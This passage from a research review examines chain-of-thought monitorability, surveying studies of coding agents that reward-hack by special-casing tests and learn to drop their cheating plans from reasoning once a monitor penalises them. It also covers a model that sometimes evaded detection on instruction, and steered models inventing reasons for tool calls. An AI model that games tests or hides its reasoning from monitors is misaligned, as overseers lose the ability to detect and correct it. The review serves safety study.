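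The collapse happened without any step reward, and Hao and colleagues did not test whether adding one would prevent it. Their critiques judge each step, but the policy learned by imitating the text of those critiques. A numerical score for each call might let GRPO distinguish between attempts that all fail, provided some calls are still readable. It could also add to the instability, as separate turn rewards did when Tan and colleagues used them with PPO.

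## How reward pressure changes what the reasoning reveals

A policy can raise a reward that depends on its reasoning text by behaving better or by wording the text differently. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass some tests. It can fix the fault, which works in 30% of its attempts, or it can cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results, which always works. A second model, the monitor, reads the agent's reasoning and takes 0.8 off the reward if the text contains a plan to cheat. With these invented numbers, the average rewards are:

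| What the agent does | Plan to cheat in the reasoning | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault | No | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats | Yes | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheats | No | 1 | 1 |

Without the monitor, cheating earns a reward of 1 whether or not the agent states its plan, so training doesn't push the agent to change what it writes about its plans. With the monitor's penalty, cheating with a stated plan earns less than an honest attempt, but cheating without one still earns 1. If the agent sometimes leaves out its plan by chance, reinforcement learning makes those attempts more likely. Hidden tests that catch the cheating itself would reduce the reward for both kinds of cheating to 0, whatever the reasoning contains.

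### Training against a monitor

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied coding agents that cheated on their tests. Such models often state in their reasoning what they are about to do, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example. A monitor with access to the reasoning caught more of the cheating than one with access only to the actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, which lowered the reward when the reasoning showed an intent to cheat. The penalty did not end the cheating, but the intent largely disappeared from the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that optimising against a monitor can encourage models to conceal reward hacking.

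In a smaller case, reported in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on short programming problems. The reward favoured passing the visible tests and avoiding the monitor's suspicion. In the version they chose to study, 86.3% of attempts were hacks, meaning they passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and only 11.2% solved the problem. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other attempts, so hacks had become slightly less likely to be flagged than other attempts.

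Anwar and colleagues chose this version because it cheated often and hid the cheating, so it shows how far the effect can go but not its typical size.

### Shorter and tidier reasoning

A reward can also remove information from the reasoning even when it doesn't target misbehaviour. Developers pay for every token, so they sometimes reward short reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that depended on whether the answer was correct, and measured how the reasoning changed.

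Anwar and colleagues base their measure on *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which splits monitorability into coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is in the text) and legibility (how well an unaided person could follow it). A judge model rates each from 0 to 4, and the score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. A readable text that leaves out half the argument, rated 2 for coverage and 4 for legibility, scores √8 ≈ 2.83.

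| Questions | Before the length penalty | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell only slightly on a four-point scale, but they were still falling when training stopped. Even with an average this close to 4, the text in a minority of attempts may no longer contain the step a supervisor would want to see.

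Penalties on style can quickly change how a model writes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm" in responses that were meant to contain no visible reasoning. With the penalty, the average mathematics attempt contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell by less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the responses were also roughly 70% shorter. The developers exempted the model's thinking mode on mathematics and reasoning tasks, so the penalty was not aimed at the reasoning itself. But a similar penalty on a reasoning trace would leave a reader unsure whether the model had stopped doubting its steps or had only stopped writing "wait".

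### What the measurements can establish

Most studies of training use a different, intervention-based test of monitorability. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's answer moves towards the hint. A monitor then reads the reasoning and decides whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. If it catches 70% and clears 90%, the score is 0.63.

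The difficulty is that some answers match the hint by coincidence. Suppose 20% of answers match without the hint and 50% match with it. The hint can then account for as little as 30 of every 50 matching answers, or 60%. Suppose also that the monitor finds signs of influence in 45% of the matching answers. Guan and colleagues, who proposed the usual metric in 2025, divide the one by the other:

0.45 / 0.6 = 75%

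Fu and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound on how often the monitor catches answers that the hint really caused. It assumes that the monitor wasted none of its detections on coincidences. If instead it flagged all the coincidences first, which make up 40% of the matching answers, only 5 points of its 45 are left for the rest:

(0.45 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.6 = 8%

The true figure could be anywhere between 8% and 75%, and more data would not narrow the range. The bounds are equal only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

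This matters for claims about training because training can move the two bounds in opposite directions. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, on logic questions with a suggested answer, training raised a small model's score by 12.45 points under the upper bound and lowered it by 6.22 points under the lower bound.

### When the reward covers only the output

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct incentive to reword it, but a reward on the output still updates the reasoning tokens, as does a reward on the tool call alone. Suppose a grader reads only the agent's final message and subtracts 0.5 if the message admits to a shortcut. The message admits it 60% of the time when the reasoning states the plan to take the shortcut and 10% of the time when the reasoning omits the plan, so the average penalties are 0.30 and 0.05. If the policy writes both kinds of reasoning equally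 often, reasoning that states the plan gets 0.125 less reward than average, and reasoning that omits it gets 0.125 more. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to state the plan in its reasoning.

Researchers call this effect spillover. Korbak and colleagues note that it could also arise because the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. If training teaches the network to make its outputs look good, it may learn to do the same with its reasoning. They also describe two slower routes. People who can see the reasoning may rate an answer differently because of it, and a reward model trained on their ratings passes that influence on to the model it trains. Developers who use the reasoning to find and patch loopholes in their training tasks may also, over several training runs, unintentionally select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

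Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that researchers have observed spillover from output rewards into the reasoning, and it suspects that the effect is large in some commercial models. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one contributor makes an informed guess that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the thinking section and the output, so training on the output shapes both.

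Ordinary reinforcement learning can nevertheless make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and format. They tested monitorability throughout the 800 training steps, mainly with hints. The table shows the average change in the monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1, by type of training data.

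| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early column makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it records the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The pattern of quick gains followed by little or no further improvement is more convincing, and Xiong and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found it. The averages also hide losses. When the 4B model trained only on science questions, its reasoning became slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on programming questions and on tests of whether a model hides its abilities.

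Training on instructions that set explicit constraints seems to help most. Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of it after 600 steps on the other data and reached the highest scores in the study, 0.639 for the larger model and 0.566 for the smaller. Those runs had 1,200 steps and the others had 800, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

Gains in monitorability did not reliably accompany gains in ability, and for some combinations of model and subject the two moved in opposite directions. The monitorability gains were associated with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not with a stronger dependence of the answer on the reasoning. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends to it more may mention them more often, which would raise the monitorability score without revealing much about other kinds of behaviour.

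Two side experiments by Xiong and colleagues are discouraging for agents that work on long tasks. Allowing longer responses during training seemed to improve performance but reduce the gains in monitorability, and training on very hard problems produced almost no gain.

### Rewarding the reasoning for being informative

If a penalty on incriminating reasoning teaches concealment, a reward for disclosure might teach the opposite. Anwar and colleagues tried this without a monitor, by rewarding reasoning that makes the output predictable. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the reward is

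r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens, p(o | x, z) is the model's probability of the output after its own reasoning, and p̄ is the average probability of the same output after each of the reasoning traces in the group. Suppose a group has four attempts, one of which cheats. The cheating program has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that led to it and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.275) = 1.07. If the reasoning had been so vague that the program was equally likely after all four traces, it would be 0.

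The model could also exploit this reward by learning a code in which an innocuous phrase stands for a particular output. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the probability of an output, given the reasoning, can move from the probability under the original model. They also cap the reward within each group so that training concentrates on the least informative traces.

They applied the method to the programming model that had learned to conceal its hacks.

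| Model | Hacks | Problems solved | Hacks the monitor flagged | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Then rewarded for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the model cheated much less, but about two thirds of its attempts neither cheated nor solved the problem. With the limit, it solved almost half the problems. The monitor missed hacks in roughly 17 of every 100 attempts, down from 85.

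The fall in cheating is surprising because the reward did not explicitly target it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways the method can work. The model can behave as before and describe that behaviour openly, or it can switch to a different kind of attempt in which its reasoning and output agree. Much of the improvement must have come from the switch, since a model that only became open about its cheating would still have cheated 86% of the time.

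The method also restored some of the monitorability lost to the length penalty. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56.3% of the loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%.

Fu and colleagues took a more direct route and had judge models grade the reasoning. They built pairs of tasks with and without an intervention, such as a suggested answer, extra evidence or an invented incentive to mislead. One of their three training methods is reinforcement learning with a reward based on a judge's assessments of the reasoning and the answer. The other two train the model to imitate a copy of itself instructed to explain how it used the intervention. All three methods generally raised monitorability under both bounds, by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor.

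Grading the reasoning does not always make it less revealing. Fu and colleagues' judge rewarded the model for describing an influence on its answer, while the monitor in OpenAI's experiment reduced the agent's reward for describing one. Rewarding openness can still fail if something else in training punishes the behaviour the model is supposed to disclose.

Both methods have possible weaknesses. Anwar and colleagues note that MacDermott and colleagues made only limited and inconsistent gains in an earlier attempt to reward models for the monitor's accuracy. They also worry that feedback from a particular monitor shows the model which monitor to satisfy. Fu and colleagues object in turn that reasoning can be informative about the output in ways unrelated to what a supervisor is looking for.

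### What developers do

OpenAI's early solution, called deliberative alignment, was to supervise the reasoning in one stage of training but not the next. The company first fine-tuned models to imitate examples whose reasoning referred to its safety rules. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the grader was given only the answer, so no reward depended on how good the reasoning looked. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, the method enables the company's models to reason about safety policies when they respond to risky prompts.

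In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the automated graders in its training do not see the reasoning. Such a rule has proved hard to follow. According to Redwood Research, a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

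Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have missed the smaller error 99 times in 100. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts to see whether the reward changes.

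That post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the disclosure. According to OpenAI, graders that could see the reasoning had scored some attempts by several models, including 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

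OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm. Graders that could see the reasoning gave about the same scores as graders that couldn't, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a smaller related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and found the same monitorability. In further experiments, it deliberately let graders see the reasoning, in most cases for more attempts than in any released model, and found no substantial change in the properties it measured.

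The reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure had raised. The remaining concern comes from the scale of commercial training. The comparison of graders could not rule out that the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the exposed attempts. In a training run of ten trillion tokens, the reviewer's guess, that would still be up to 1.5 billion tokens. If a model mentioned troubling goals only rarely, and the grader marked it down each time, training could remove those mentions without changing the average monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%.

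Fine-tuning can also pass uninformative reasoning from one model to another. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit the problem from one whose training had gone wrong.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026, there was reason to think that reinforcement learning made a model's reasoning harder to disguise. OpenAI and several universities had tested whether models can control their reasoning on request, for example by reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this ability more than tenfold, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI presented the result as good news, since a model that cannot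 control its reasoning cannot easily disguise it.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reversed the trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to violate safety and security restrictions, but also harder to monitor. It has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Astra's system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

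The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could control its reasoning 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. These figures may not be comparable with the 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, since the rate depends heavily on the length of the reasoning.

OpenAI's overview does not give a cause, so Astra is not evidence that rewarding the reasoning caused the damage. Forkast blames a change in the network's architecture that lets more of the computation happen outside the text, but OpenAI's overview does not mention one. Korbak and colleagues had warned that such architectures could weaken monitoring. Spillover, inherited reasoning and greater ability are also possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

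OpenAI has since begun to track monitorability while models are in training, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists tests of it both during training and before deployment. The company has also published much of its test suite, so other developers can run the same tests, and has added results for older models to their system cards. Outside assessors will examine the training itself. thezvi's blog post on OpenAI's agreements with them, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will assess, including whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to work against the company and whether reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

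### Whether to grade the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, make the best-known case for leaving reasoning ungraded. A reward that depends only on the answer shapes the reasoning only by how much the reasoning helps to reach that answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. Once a grader scores the reasoning, the model can learn to keep those things out of it too, so a supervisor has to read it with the same suspicion as the outputs.

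Their case is stronger for hard problems, where a model has to use its reasoning as working memory because it cannot do a long chain of computation while producing a single token. On easier problems, it may reason openly out of habit, and this habit is mainly what training can remove. Choosing a search query is usually easy in this sense, so the reasoning before a routine tool call is probably among the kinds that training can remove more easily.

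Reasoning may still become hard to read even if developers leave it alone. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English, and they expect the risk to grow with more reinforcement learning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may eventually need a second model to translate the reasoning into readable text. A grader that rewards clear language would act directly against this drift.

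The other argument for grading is that it can improve the reasoning. In the mathematics experiments, the model trained only on outcomes often reached right answers through faulty steps, which gives little reason to trust it with problems whose answers nobody can check. Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising the process might make models reason more safely and would help on tasks where the outcome is hard to evaluate. They advise against committing unconditionally to preserving reasoning in its present form, and say a developer might reasonably accept slightly lower monitorability in exchange for much better alignment.

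It is unknown how much such a trade would reduce monitorability when a policy uses tools. A policy that can give the name of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille's grandfather from memory might write that it is searching only to confirm it. If a judge scored its thoughts against a list of goals for each question, it could earn more reward by writing that it needs to find the father first. That thought would be clearer and would match the list, but a supervisor would learn less from it about why the policy searched. Long and colleagues and Jiang and Ferraro graded thoughts this way and measured accuracy and tool use, but they did not measure how the rewards affected monitorability.

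## Whether the written reasoning determines the tool call

A policy might write that it first has to identify the father of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille, then search for him. To test whether the written thought caused the search, researchers change something and check whether the search changes too.

### How researchers test the dependence

Most of the tests go back to two papers from 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al.) showed that a hidden cue in the prompt can sway a model's answer while the model's explanation gives a different reason. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed.

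In the search example, cutting the reasoning short would remove the thought about the father, and corrupting it might change the father to the mother. Filler would replace the thought with a row of dots, which gives the network as many tokens to compute over but no content. If the policy then searches for something else, the search depended on the text.

If the search stays the same, the question alone may have been enough to produce it, or the model may have corrected the mistake later in its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata changed the reasoning of several open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. The models usually recovered, larger ones more reliably, though changes early in the reasoning did more damage. So if an answer stays the same after a thought is corrupted, that is only weak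 evidence that the thought was irrelevant.

Other tests use the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict what the model will do. Like the scoring head of a PRM, the usual kind turns the activations at one layer and token into a probability, here of a tool call. But training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random case with a tool call a higher score than a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

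A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether it affects the call, researchers steer the activations. They average the activations over cases with a call and over cases without one, take the difference v, and add it while the model runs:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from calling a tool.

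| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cue in the prompt | The explanation can omit a real influence | Whether the rest of the reasoning mattered |
| Cutting or corrupting the reasoning | The call depends on the part that changed | What an unchanged call means |
| Filler instead of reasoning | If the call gets worse, it needed the content and not just extra tokens | Which part of the content it needed |
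| Reasoning from a different case | The call follows the text even against the facts | How often the text decides when nobody has swapped it |
| Probing | The activations predict the call | Whether the network uses what the probe found |
| Steering | The direction v can change the call | Whether it does so without the push, and by what route |

### Predicting a call before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) probed two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The main test was When2Call, a benchmark in which the correct response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no tool fits. A second test, built from BFCL, mixed requests that the available tools could handle with requests that they could not.

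They recorded the activations at nine points, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning, and trained probes at each point to predict whether the model would call a tool. The best probes trained on activations from before the reasoning had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both tests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same overall pattern, but its early and late predictions agreed less often.

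The reasoning may therefore have changed the decision in up to a fifth of the cases, although the early probe must have been wrong in some of them. Being able to predict a decision early also does not prove that the model made it before reasoning. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the request already makes a refusal likely, whether the model decides before or during its reasoning. A probe might only pick up features of the request.

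Esakkiraja and colleagues do not compare their probes with a classifier given only the words of the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) made that comparison in *Computation, Not Memory* for a different task, in which an agent must track which files are locked. For Qwen3-8B, their probes recovered the lock states with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, and a word-frequency classifier reached 0.77. The probes' success on that task is therefore little evidence that the network had computed anything beyond the text in its context.

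Probes can also predict whether a model needs a tool, as distinct from whether it will call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models tasks ranging from simple sums to questions about invented events, first without tools. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. A probe on the activations from before the response predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. The models' actual calls matched the label poorly. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

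### Pushing the decision one way or the other

Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether the signal was causal. They computed the steering vector from activations before the reasoning and tried it on 100 new cases for each model, test and direction. They steered the model away from calling a tool in cases where it had called one, and towards calling one in cases where it had not. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting. GLM-Z1-9B could not run with its reasoning switched off in their setup.

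| Model and test | Call removed, with reasoning | Call removed, no reasoning | Call added, with reasoning | Call added, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the detailed results with reasoning range from 11% to 79% at this setting and fall as low as 3% with weaker steering. As a control, the researchers added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no decisions in any model or test, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

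The researchers took the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they added it throughout the run, including while the model wrote its reasoning and its call. The flips therefore show that this direction influences the decision, but not that the model's state before the reasoning had already determined it.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without it in every comparison at this setting, and more than twice as easy on When2Call. If the reasoning had no effect on a decision the network had already made, switching it off should make little difference to steering. The extra tokens may have given the vector more chances to act, or the vector may have changed what the model wrote, and the text then changed the call.

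Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, intervened more precisely on models running without reasoning. Changing one verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", switched the first token of Qwen3-8B's output from the start of a tool call to ordinary text. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions over 300 pairs of requests, at layer 24 and only at the last token of the prompt. Adding that difference produced a tool call on every new "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it removed the call from every "write"-type one.

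The same vector also worked, though less reliably, in long customer-service conversations with up to 43 tools. It removed 36.7% of the tool calls and added a call in 70.0% of the turns that had been text replies. A random vector of the same size removed 1.5% of the calls and added none. Similar vectors controlled whether the model called a tool in all seven models that the researchers tested.

Gong and colleagues also found that the decision depends mostly on whether the request suppresses a default tendency to call a tool. The prompt's instructions and tool descriptions alone made a call likely, with an average probability of 0.85 for a neutrally worded request. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that lowered this probability to 0.004. At least for simple requests, then, a single pass through the network can determine whether the model calls a tool, without any written reasoning.

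### Reasoning that justifies the flip

Esakkiraja and colleagues also examined the reasoning after steering. In one case, a user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play songs. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user might want the song played through the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

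Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and sorted the change into one of six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 responses in which steering had added a call. In 108 of these, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. They also agreed on 88 responses in which steering had removed a call. Only 4 of these contained invented support. In the rest, the reasoning wavered between the options (32), hedged at length (29) or argued fluently for the new decision (23).

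This makes the reasoning a less reliable explanation of a call, because a plausible argument appeared whether or not the researchers had tampered with the decision. But the invented support is partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers added calls only in cases where the model had originally made none, often because no tool fitted or the request was incomplete. Almost any argument for a call in those cases would be poor.

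The invented arguments also don't show that the text had no effect. In the volume example, the vector may have biased the reasoning towards a tool, and the reasoning may then have led to the call. The reasoning would then be one cause of the call without revealing the vector's influence. Replacing the steered reasoning with the original text, while keeping the vector, would help show whether the text affected the call, but Esakkiraja and colleagues did not try this.

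### A task in which the call follows the text

Mouseli and Moayedi ran this kind of replacement in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches one random file between locked and unlocked. The system announces which file changed but not whether it is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

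The researchers measured how many attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. They ran Qwen3-8B for 500 episodes of up to eight turns in each condition. Without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts involved a locked file. With reasoning before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the context. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Qwen3-8B also completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents were not just more cautious.

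Most of the benefit came from fresh reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning at each turn lowered the violation rate by 20.9 points, while keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which could be chance. In episodes of sixteen turns, however, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old reasoning can also mislead a model. In 75 cases, the agent's earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later announcement meant that the file was locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases with the note in its context and in 10 without it. With both the note and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21. Correct reasoning at one turn may therefore have little to do with whether a call several turns later is right.

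To find out why the fresh reasoning helped, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions for each model and varied the text just before the command. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
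| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

These rates are higher than in the full episodes because the decisions come from later turns and the method differs, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. The dots made no clear difference, so extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit.

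The most surprising result came from the accurate table, which gave the agent exactly the facts it needed. The agent still often moved files that the table listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B ran the lock-checking command 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. Having the lock states was not enough, presumably because the model's own reasoning also connected those states to the rule and chose a command.

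### Swapping the reasoning

In the strongest test, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started locked or unlocked. Nothing later in either history mentioned that file's lock. They had the model reason about each version, then swapped the two reasoning traces.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs. When the researchers swapped in the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap and in none before it. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. The command followed the reasoning even though the correct fact was still in the context.

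The researchers also tried a smaller edit, changing only the words in the reasoning that described the file as locked or unlocked. This had almost no effect; it altered whether the model moved the file in just one pair. In one edited trace, the text read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the model left the file alone. The command seems to have depended on the conclusion or plan, not on the fact that originally led to it.

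Corruption tests can mislead when the edit is small. A researcher who had tried only the small edit might have concluded that the reasoning had no effect on the command, but replacing all of it changed the command in more than a third of the pairs.

The swap worked less consistently when the file's lock had also changed once during the episode, which meant the agent had to update the starting value. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. For Qwen3.5-9B the swap made little difference: it moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own. Its own reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B move locked files far less often (7 times, against 98 without reasoning) but did not help it identify safe moves, since it moved unlocked files 12 times with reasoning and 13 times without.

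### Whether the findings conflict

One set of experiments suggests that the decision precedes the reasoning, and the other suggests that the command follows the reasoning, but they concern different decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted whether a model would call a tool at all, which usually depends on comparing one request with a few tool descriptions. In the file task, the agent has to combine several events and apply a rule to the result. The simplest explanation for both results is that a network can make the first kind of decision in a single pass but needs written steps for the second.

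This fits Korbak and colleagues' point that a model needs its reasoning as working memory for hard problems. A network processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it writes something.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can complete without passing through readable text, and gives an algorithm that calculates an upper bound on it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to open models and finds that it mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. By design, ordinary reinforcement learning and prompting don't change this measure, so it gives a limit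 set by the architecture rather than by what the model has learned.

The call-or-no-call decision fits easily within that limit, since Gong and colleagues could read and change it at layer 24 of 36. The file task probably fits too, because an episode has only three lock changes, and working out whether a file has changed an odd or even number of times is a short calculation. But the limit is an upper bound, so a particular model may still be unable to do a calculation that fits within it in a single pass. Reasoning helped in the file task because these models failed without it, though their architecture probably didn't make success without it impossible.

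Differences between model sizes give some support to this reading. In Mouseli and Moayedi's runs, reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 11.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter one, mostly because the larger model made fewer errors without reasoning. If the benefit keeps shrinking, a stronger model might do the same task equally well with or without written reasoning, and its commands might then depend less on that reasoning. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, however, and the smaller models did not follow a steady pattern.

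Their tests of what the model could report without reasoning also support part of the explanation. They asked whether a given file was locked and measured how well the model's probabilities for the two answers distinguished locked files from unlocked ones. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.99 if the lock had not changed since the history last stated its value. If it had changed an odd number of times, the AUROC was 0.28, worse than guessing, because the model favoured the outdated value. Reasoning raised that AUROC to 0.77. In these cases, the model could not reliably report the correct state before it reasoned.

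However, failure to track lock changes explains few of the errors. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on log files 112 times in the full episodes. In 106 of those cases, the last stated value was "locked" and the lock had not changed since. The model could usually report such a value correctly, but it moved the file anyway. Reasoning must therefore have helped the model apply the rule as well as track the locks, as the results with the accurate table also suggest.

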